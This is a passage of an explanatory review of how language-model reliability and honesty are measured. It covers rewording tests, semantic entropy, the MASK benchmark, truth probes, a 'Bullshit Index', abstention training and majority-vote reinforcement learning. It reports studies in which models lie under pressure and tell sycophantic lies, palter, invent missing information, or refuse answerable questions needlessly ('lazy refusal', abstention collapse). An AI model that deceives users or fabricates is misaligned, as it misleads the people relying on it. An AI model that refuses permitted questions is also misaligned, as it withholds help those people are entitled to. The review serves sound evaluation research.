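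GPT-5 was the most reliable model. Its accuracy was 95.9% on the original test, but its success rate fell to about 78% when it had to pass all ten prompts, a relative drop of 18.3%. The relative drop was 54.7% for a version of GPT-3.5 and 61.8% for a very small Qwen model. The ranking also changed, with Google's Gemma 3 27B placing 17th on accuracy and 7th on the stricter measure.

Part of the fall comes from requiring a model to pass all ten prompts, rather than from sensitivity to wording. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual figure is higher, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain cases. Some of the related prompts were also harder than the originals, for example when "at least 400 words" became "around 450 words". To isolate the effect of wording, an evaluator could compare ten runs of the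 original prompt with runs of ten rewordings that leave the task unchanged.

### Difficulty and avoidance in older models

Users often judge whether to trust an answer by how hard the question seems. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the latest from 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text transformations such as reordering a list. The researchers estimated how hard people would expect each item to be and gave it to the models in 15 wordings.

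The models did worse on items that people expected to be harder, so human expectations partly predicted errors. But in most tasks, no difficulty level was low enough for a model to be trusted never to fail. GPT-4's science answers were an exception and were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy on the easiest items, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were mostly on medium and hard items.

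Zhou and colleagues also divided answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models and those with further training gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. Avoidance did not generally increase with difficulty. In a separate experiment, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. Relying on these checks came close to being safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify.

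The claim that models became less reliable depends partly on how Zhou and colleagues counted avoidance. Older models trained only to predict text often gave replies that could not be read as answers. The researchers counted these replies as avoidance, so some of those models' apparent caution was a failure to understand the task. Users would at least notice such a failure, and the later models were less reliable in the sense that their failures were harder to notice.

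More recently, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of only 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, but 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its measure is almost the same as the ratio Zhou and colleagues used, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The fall in avoidance was therefore not inevitable, and progress has depended on the developer's choices.

Rabanser and colleagues found that every model's accuracy fell as GAIA's tasks became harder, which agrees with the older result. GAIA has only three difficulty levels, too few to show whether recent models have a range of easy tasks on which they never fail. Zhou and colleagues found that further training made models less sensitive to wording but left pockets of variation, and the results for GPT-5 and other recent models fit that pattern.

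### When agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement between a model's answers is evidence of truth if the model would probably have contradicted itself had it been wrong. Two random guesses at a person's birthday match only once in 365 attempts, so a match suggests that the model is doing more than guessing. Two random guesses on a yes-or-no question match half the time, so agreement there is much weaker evidence.

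Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions five times each. On 70 of them, the model is right every time. On another 20, it guesses wrong every time, but its guesses vary. On the last ten, it gives the same false answer every time. The model's answers are consistent on 80 questions and correct on 70 of those, so its accuracy is 70% overall and 87.5% on the questions it answers consistently. Asking each question a thousand times would not raise the second figure, because the model would keep giving the same false answers to the last ten.

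Agreement at a temperature of zero is even weaker evidence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% to Sydney, 35% to Canberra and 25% to Melbourne as the capital of Australia. With ordinary randomness, repeating the question would quickly reveal the model's uncertainty. At a temperature of zero, it would answer Sydney nearly every time, which a user could easily mistake for knowledge.

As with a panel of graders, asking a different model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy overall, but on the hardest questions, models from different families chose the same wrong answers. The study suggests that overlapping training data or similar learned associations could explain this, but it can't identify the cause. The questions were also multiple choice, so models were more likely to give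 the same wrong answer by chance than if they had answered freely. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

### Semantic entropy

A simple count of matching answers fails when a model words the same answer in several ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by comparing meanings. They want to detect confabulations, their term for false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D.

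The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a temperature of 1 so that its answers can vary.
2. Use a language model to decide whether each answer implies the other, given the question. If both do, put them in the same group. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
3. Estimate the probability of each meaning by adding up the probabilities of the answers in its group and scaling the totals so that they sum to 1. If the model's probabilities are not available, use the share of answers in each group.
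4. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings are spread.

With P for the probability of each meaning, the formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ P × ln P

Using shares of ten answers to the question about Australia's capital, the results would be:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Canberra, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Canberra seven times, Sydney twice, Melbourne once | 0.80 |
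| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| Sydney ten times | 0 |

If the calculation treated each wording as a separate answer, the first row would also score 2.30, and the score could not distinguish the same answer in different words from guesses. A system can use the score to decide when to warn the user, run a search or decline to answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions in trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic, using six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. On average, it scored 0.79 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Entropy based on wording scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. A classifier trained on the model's internal states also scored 0.69, and it did worse when new questions differed from its training questions. Semantic entropy needs no such training,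 but it requires about ten times as many answers.

The method needs an extra step for long answers, because two biographies of the same person may mention different things. The researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions. If its new answers disagreed with the claim or with one another, they treated the claim as suspect. This worked better overall than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

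High semantic entropy does not always mean that an answer is false. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm. A request with many correct answers, such as naming any Australian city, would cause the same problem.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats every time

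The last row of the table shows the more serious weakness. A model that always replies Sydney has a semantic entropy of zero. The calculation uses only the model's own answers, so it can't distinguish a stable error from knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help in such cases. These cases include errors learned from false training data, such as imitative falsehoods, as well as systematic mistakes in reasoning and false answers that training has rewarded. Detecting these errors requires other evidence, such as an answer key, a trustworthy source or a measurement of what the model represents as true.

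The value of the method therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors are one of the main kinds, because semantic entropy did better than the trained classifier, even though the classifier could in principle detect stable errors too. This is suggestive but not conclusive. The classifier was simple and had only 400 training examples for each set of questions, so it may have done badly for other reasons.

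The proportion may also differ in newer models. If developers train a model to decline when it would otherwise guess, arbitrary errors should become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be stable. Semantic entropy would then detect a smaller share of the model's falsehoods, even though the model had become more truthful.

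## Tests that separate lying from not knowing

A model that gives the same false answer every time may be mistaken, or it may be stating something it represents as false, for example because the prompt makes a false answer useful. An answer key can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator also has to measure what the model represents as true.

### How MASK works

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's statement under pressure with its answers when it has no reason to mislead. The paper defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true.

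Their test has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator gives the model a prompt in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as winning a grant.
2. Separately, the evaluator asks a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, two related questions check that the model's other answers fit.
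3. A grading model records which answer each reply commits to. "Some people say" commits to nothing.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the neutral answers to measure honesty, and the neutral answers with the facts to measure accuracy.

Suppose the prompt casts the model as press officer to a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty. The possible outcomes include:

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
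|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Above 5% | Praises the politician, gives no rate | Evasive | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Different each time | Not above 5% | No belief | No belief |

The lying model in the second row and the mistaken model in the third make the same false statement. In the fifth row, the model's statement is true but still counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's neutral answers.

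### Larger models were more accurate but not more honest

The table below lists Ren and colleagues' results for five of the models. The last column is the share of answers that were honest, excluding answers that were neither honest nor lies.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Accuracy | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 64% |
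| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 51% |

The official honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can score well by being evasive or by having no stable belief to contradict. This is mostly how Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, got the highest score in the study, 87%.

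Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The honesty correlation is partly due to small models that lack beliefs, and it weakened but stayed negative when Ren and colleagues removed the examples on which a model had no belief. On a stricter measure that requires a model not to lie in any of ten runs, the correlation disappeared. In a LessWrong post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

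A reader of that post proposed the measure in the last column. One of the researchers replied that evasions belong in the denominator, because a model that always evades tells no lies. Both measures are reasonable, but a user who needs an answer will probably care more about the honest share.

Across the ten runs, lies also cluster on certain prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42% of the examples. If it had an independent 26.6% chance of lying on every run of every example, the figure would be about 95%.

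### The leaderboard in October 2026

The data company Scale AI, which helped build the test, ranks models on the 500 private examples. In late October 2026, Scale Labs' *MASK* listed four models tied for first, with honesty scores from 94.2% to 96.3%. One was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning turned on, at 95.3%. The four tie because a model ranks below another only if the other's entire confidence interval is higher.

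The top score on Scale AI's *MASK* page was 96.1% in September 2025, which leaves the test little room to distinguish the best models. It is also a poor guide to the newest models. Scale Labs' home page lists GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in several other rankings but does not include MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

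A score of 95% counts evasions and missing beliefs as well as honest answers. According to Scale Labs, the first two make up roughly 25% to 35% of results. If that holds for the top-scoring models, they gave an honest answer on only about 60% to 70% of the examples.

Reasoning before answering helps some models but not others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82% with reasoning and 72% without it, while OpenAI's o3-mini scores 50%, 49% and 47% as its reasoning effort increases. Training for honesty probably matters more. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that such training reduced lying, which the company measures with MASK. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's project, reports that most of the seven newer models it covers fit the earlier trend of more capable models being less honest. The other two were much more honest than the trend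 predicts and were also among the most accurate. The preview gives no figures, but if it is right, capable models do not have to be less honest.

None of these scores estimates how often a model lies in ordinary use, because the prompt writers tested seven existing models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, to look for situations that would make them lie.

### Whether a neutral answer is a belief

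Ren and colleagues treat a belief as an answer that stays the same across related questions when nothing pushes the model to mislead. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the French capital. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often, which the researchers take as evidence that beliefs are worth measuring.

The checks filter out most guesses. A model that answers yes or no at random has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer three times. If it also guesses on both related questions, its chance of passing every check falls to one in 16. When the answers vary, the model has no belief to contradict, so MASK does not record a lie. This avoids counting confusion as lying, but it raises the honesty score.

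MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers under neutral questioning, so it can't detect a lie that the model tells in both cases. If training had taught a model to deny some fact in all circumstances, its answers would agree with one another and MASK would count it as honest but inaccurate.

Ren and colleagues also followed GPT-4o's statements with a question meant to take it out of its role and let it admit to lying. Its replies agreed with the test result in 83.6% of the cases that the test had marked as honest or lying. This suggests that the model often had the true answer available when it gave the false one. But the neutral questions and the follow-up both rely on the model's own replies, so both could be wrong in the same way.

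In 27% of the private examples, the evaluator does not ask the model what it believes. The prompt gives the model a fact in confidence, such as a product's defect, and encourages it to tell the user something else. MASK assumes that the model believes the fact it was given, so a model that overlooked the fact would appear to be lying.

Automatic grading also adds uncertainty. On 150 examples, its verdicts matched those based on human labels 86.4% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one lies more than the other.

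### Playing a role

An actor who says false things on stage is not lying, because the audience knows it is a play. Ren and colleagues therefore left out obvious role-play, fiction and silly requests, such as asking the model to say the Moon is made of cheese. They wrote the scenarios so that the output could plausibly deceive someone, but they did not check the model's intent in each case.

Whether an assigned role excuses a falsehood depends mostly on what the user knows. A customer who asks a company's chatbot about a defect cannot see its instructions to deny it, so it seems right to call the denial a lie. The case is less clear when a user asks a model to continue a false article or write disinformation, because that user already knows the text is false and the model is helping to deceive other people. Such requests make up 33% of the private examples, and a model that fails them may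 be too obedient rather than inclined to deceive its users.

In the original study, no type of scenario accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so obedience to people who want false text can't explain all of them. An evaluator who cares mainly about users should still report the types separately. MASK also leaves out lies of omission, so a press officer who mentions only the favourable half of a statistic would count as honest or evasive.

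### Reading truth from a model's activations

Another approach avoids asking the model and looks inside it. As a model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict from these numbers whether the sentence is true. Researchers train one as follows:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain".
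2. They run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer.
3. They use logistic regression to find a weight for each number, so that the weighted total is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They test the formula on statements that they did not use in training.

With h for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, the probe's estimate is

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

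Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Researchers call the list of weights a "truth direction" because moving the activations in that direction raises the probability.

Probes can work very well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and every probe had a discrimination score (where 0.5 is guessing) above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on unfamiliar topics, using a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average was 0.90 for statements about the locations of cities and 0.72 for statements about what drugs treat.

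These results are good evidence that activations contain information distinguishing true statements from false ones, but they do not show that the model uses this information when it generates text.

### What a probe may be tracking instead

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, object that a probe may track something that merely accompanies truth in its training statements. "Paris is in France" is true, widely believed and often written. A probe trained on such examples could learn any of these features and score equally well.

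They supported the objection by showing that probes trained on plain statements failed on the same statements with "not" added. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found the same failure in early layers. In layers 4 to 10, the discrimination score on negated statements was close to 0, so the probe got true and false almost exactly backwards. It may have been detecting whether words such as "Paris" and "France" belong together, regardless of the "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

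The newer result weakens the example but not the objection, since a probe that works on negated statements could still be tracking what most people believe. Common misconceptions would make a better test because the popular answer differs from the true one. An evaluator could train a probe on ordinary facts and apply it to misconceptions that the model rejects when asked neutrally. If the probe rated those misconceptions as true, it would probably be tracking popular belief.

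The training labels are also a problem for measuring honesty, because they record what is true rather than what the model believes. A good probe of the model's beliefs should disagree with the labels wherever the model is mistaken, so if the model makes mistakes, perfect agreement would suggest that the probe isn't measuring its beliefs.

### Whether probes carry over to new kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports the most informative recent test because it covers lies as well as plain statements. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four. But a probe trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work on the five types. A probe trained on what the researchers call expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on those types, well below chance.

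A probe trained on all the types of lie together did well on all of them, so the model has a direction that covers every type tested. This does not solve the practical problem, because the researchers needed examples of each type to find that direction, and a developer worried about an unfamiliar type has none.

Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Probes transferred much better between sycophantic lies and the five types of truth in base models than in chat models.

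*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports more pessimistic results. Probes trained on one task generally failed on others, because the directions they learned had little in common. The two papers are compatible if some directions are general and others are specific to a task, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes. For now, a probe's results are much more trustworthy on the kinds of statement it has already passed tests on.

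### Indifference to truth

If a model has no beliefs, it can't lie in MASK's sense. *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that language models are built to produce text that resembles human writing, not to describe the world. It takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom liars care what the truth is because they want to hide it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. On this view, a model produces true and false answers by the same process, which isn't aimed at truth, and both "lie" and "hallucination" misdescribe it.

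Liang and colleagues turned indifference into something measurable in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). Their Bullshit Index compares how probable the model internally considers each claim with whether it asserts the claim:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and assertion|

Suppose a model fully believes five claims and fully disbelieves another five:

| Behaviour | Believed claims asserted | Disbelieved claims asserted | Correlation | Index |
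|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always lies | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignores its beliefs | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 1 |

The consistent liar scores 0, the same as the honest model, because its assertions depend entirely on what it believes. Evaluators therefore need to report the index together with a measure of lying. The index is also undefined for a model that asserts all ten claims, because a correlation requires some variation. A sales assistant that praised every product would therefore get no score, even though it would be obviously indifferent to the truth.

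Liang and colleagues also built a 2,400-scenario test for four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). They found that training on human feedback made bullshit significantly worse, and that reasoning before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering. MASK would miss paltering because it counts only explicit falsehoods.

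Levinstein and Herrmann are sceptical about probes, but they reject the argument that a system trained to predict text cannot have beliefs. Tracking what is true may help a model predict text, just as accurate eyesight helps an animal survive even though evolution does not select for accuracy itself. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model tracks what is true.

The Bullshit Index gives some support to this reply. It requires an estimate of what the model believes, so it can't show that a model has no beliefs. If training raises the index, the model's assertions must have followed that estimate more closely before training than after. A completely indifferent model would already have the highest possible index, so training couldn't raise it.

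## Experiments in which one goal is gained at another's cost

Liang and colleagues found that training on human feedback, which is meant to make answers more helpful, also made models more prone to bullshit. Other changes to a model or its instructions have similar side effects. The remedy depends on why the two goals conflict. The model may be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones, the scoring may reward only one of the goals, or the conflict may lie in what people use the model for.

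### Fewer falsehoods and fewer answers

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce false answers on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

The published scores allow us to work out how many answers were wrong. With no error penalty, a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. With a penalty of 1, it is the share right minus the share wrong, so the difference between the two scores is the share wrong. GPT-5 scored 0.49 and 0.05 on its own, which means 49% right and 44% wrong. With the consistency check it scored 0.42 and 0.28, which means 42% right and 14% wrong. The same calculation for all four models gives these results per 100 questions, before and after adding the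 check:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 72% → 87% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 53% → 75% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 51% → 71% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 55% → 63% | 0.30 |

If L is the penalty for a wrong answer, measured in correct answers, the break-even penalty is the value of L above which the check improves the overall score. For GPT-5, the check loses 7 right answers and removes 30 wrong ones, so it improves the score when 30 × L is greater than 7, or when L is above about 0.23. (The published scores are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.27.) Anyone who thinks a false answer does at least a third as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer GPT-5 with the check.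 But a ranking by accuracy would place all four models lower with the check, so the conflict is partly a result of the scoring.

About a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave with this check were wrong, even though its two attempts had agreed. The check also takes more computation than a single answer, because every question requires two answers and a comparison.

### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the scoring stated in the prompt. The following scores all use an error penalty of 1:

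| Model | Plain question | Penalty stated | Plain question with check | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty and using the check each helped every model. Using both was only slightly better than using the more effective one alone, probably because they remove many of the same doubtful answers.

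When the prompt told the models that errors carried no penalty, the modified system also scored slightly higher than the plain one. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, rose from 50% to 51%. With no penalty there is no reason to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The result shows that a system can be cautious or bold as instructed, but not that the check reduced falsehoods without losing right answers.

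OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini on plain questions because it was more cautious, not because it knew less. It got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

Better scoring does not remove the whole conflict. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. This means that fewer than 75% of each model's attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. The remaining conflict comes from the models, which overestimated their chance of being right even when told the penalty for an error.

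The right penalty also depends on the user's purposes, but since users rarely state one, the developer has to choose it for them.

### Instructions to be careful

Instructing a model to abstain more is the easiest way to make it do so. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information they needed for a question, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average rating was at least 90%. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, this reduced the share of all multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions answered wrongly from 13.1% to 8.9%. Selective accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.7%, but coverage fell from 100% to 87.6%.

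The method also lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 86.9% to 78.6% (coverage multiplied by selective accuracy). It gave up about 8.3 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 4.2 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Şenol classes 69% of the abstentions as lost value, meaning needless refusals. Because the models were usually right to begin with, even a fairly well-targeted refusal was likely to discard a correct answer. The multiple-choice format probably adds to this, since a model that is unsure can often still pick the right option.

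*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared an instruction to abstain with an automatic gate on three older OpenAI models. The gate blocked answers that varied between attempts, changed when the question was reworded or had little overlap with the supplied text. With the instruction, GPT-4o refused one of ten answerable questions. The gate refused none of them, but when two supplied sources contradicted each other, it let GPT-4o answer as if there were no conflict seven times out of ten, because the model consistently repeated one source. Using both methods stopped these unsupported answers but did not prevent the needless refusal. With only ten questions of each kind, the exact rates are unreliable, but the two methods clearly fail in different ways.

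### Questions that have no answer

Other questions have no definite answer or leave out essential information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

Their test combines 20 datasets, which together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others are out of date, subjective or incomplete. For three of the datasets, the researchers took existing mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They also kept the original problems, so that a model could not succeed by refusing everything. A reply counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by asking for the missing information. The main measure is the share of unanswerable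 questions on which the model abstains.

No model did well across all the datasets, and making Llama models larger had almost no effect. More surprisingly, when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, they found that reasoning training had reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where one of the reasoning models, s1, became more accurate on answerable questions. When the researchers let s1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose again, while its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

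A second comparison points to the reward as a cause. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, published a version after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved when the model learned from example answers and from human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Such training rewards a correct final answer, so if every training problem has one, the model is never rewarded for pointing out that a problem has none. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in older models, where further training replaced avoidance with both right and wrong answers.

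The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed. A small Llama model was used to classify each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that some newer models abstain far more readily, although that test covers facts a model doesn't know rather than questions nobody could answer.

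Reasoning models may also recognise the problem without acting on it. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the models' reasoning that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that such models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this gap inside ten smaller models. They compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention, just before it wrote its first token. The difference between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average discrimination score of 0.81. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the model still favoured answering. Parts of earlier layers built up a preference for answering,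 and parts of later layers counteracted it too weakly to reverse it.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program to decide from the activity of those parts whether to answer or abstain. It chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and it reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The activity therefore contained information that could have improved the models' decisions but was not being used. However, a model that recognises unanswerable questions can still get answerable ones wrong.

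In this case the user's purposes seldom conflict, since few people want a model to invent their dog's weight. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention on Kirichenko and colleagues' test without causing many more needless refusals, which also suggests that the two goals are partly compatible.

### Training a model to abstain

Putting the error penalty into training is the obvious remedy, but it can make a model abstain on every question. *KARL* (2026) describes this collapse under a common scheme that scores a correct answer 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0. A model that is right on 30% of its attempts averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 when it answers, so it immediately scores better by always abstaining. The training method generates several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once every reply is "I don't know", they all score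 0 and none is above average, so learning stops before the model finds out which questions it could have answered.

Systems that search the web have an additional reason to refuse, since refusing is much easier than running several searches. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal" and counters it by adjusting the reward for abstaining. The reward is smaller on questions the model can often answer. It also falls when the model refuses too much overall and rises when it refuses too little. This is a sensible way to prevent collapse, but it requires an estimate of how often the model can answer each question, and a poor estimate would reward the wrong refusals.

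*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. The first trained the model with a reward that penalised errors. The second left the model's answers unchanged and trained a separate selector, a modified copy of the model that estimates the probability that a proposed answer is correct. The system shows an answer only if that probability is above a stated threshold. The main tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which correspond to error penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7.

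Training the model itself produced no consistent gain. The selector did better than a simpler filter, in which the original model judged its own answers and the researchers corrected its confidence on a separate set of questions. These are the averages on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Method | Coverage | Wrong among answers given | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
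| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26.4 | 4.5 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. The selector gave nearly 11 more right answers per 100 questions with about the same number of wrong ones, so both coverage and selective accuracy improved. This is the clearest case here of an intervention that improved both. It did so because the selector distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, whereas changing the threshold alone would have improved one measure and worsened the other.

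The improvement carried over poorly to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The selector again beat the filter but scored below zero, so the system would have done better by never answering. Terven and colleagues had set its confidence levels on TriviaQA and did not readjust them for NQ-Open. Even on TriviaQA, the system left more than two-thirds of the questions unanswered. The researchers also graded answers by matching them to the wording of the answer key, which can mark a correct answer wrong, though the TriviaQA result held up in a partial review by people.

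The failure of direct training is weak evidence against that method in general. Each run used only 504 questions and 252 updates on a single machine, far less than a commercial developer would use. Terven and colleagues also cite TruthRL, an earlier project that reported gains from a similar reward under different conditions.

### Training towards the majority answer

A developer can also use test-time reinforcement learning to train a model to answer consistently on problems that have no answer key. The model attempts each problem many times, a program treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards every attempt that reached it.

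Consider ten invented questions. On seven of them, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If training succeeds completely, the model will always give the answer that was most common before:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 51% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the seven questions | 60% | 100% |
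| Accuracy on the three questions | 30% | 0% |
| Questions with the same answer every time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Accuracy and consistency both improve on average, which helps explain the method's appeal. But the model can no longer answer the three questions correctly, and its mistakes on them are harder to detect. Before training, asking again would have revealed its uncertainty, but now all ten answers have zero semantic entropy, so this measure can't be used to tell the three false answers from the seven true ones.

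*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more common, which gives it a larger majority in the next round. Wrong majorities are much more common on harder questions, so the method is most dangerous where a model most needs to improve. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that most proposed remedies treat a wrong majority as a fixed fault, although the damage develops during training.

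*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a very small Qwen model trained in this way on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Its majority answer was almost never correct. During training, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. The model was probably bad at these problems from the start, so the fall in accuracy may have been small. The experiment still clearly shows that consistency can approach its maximum while truthfulness disappears.

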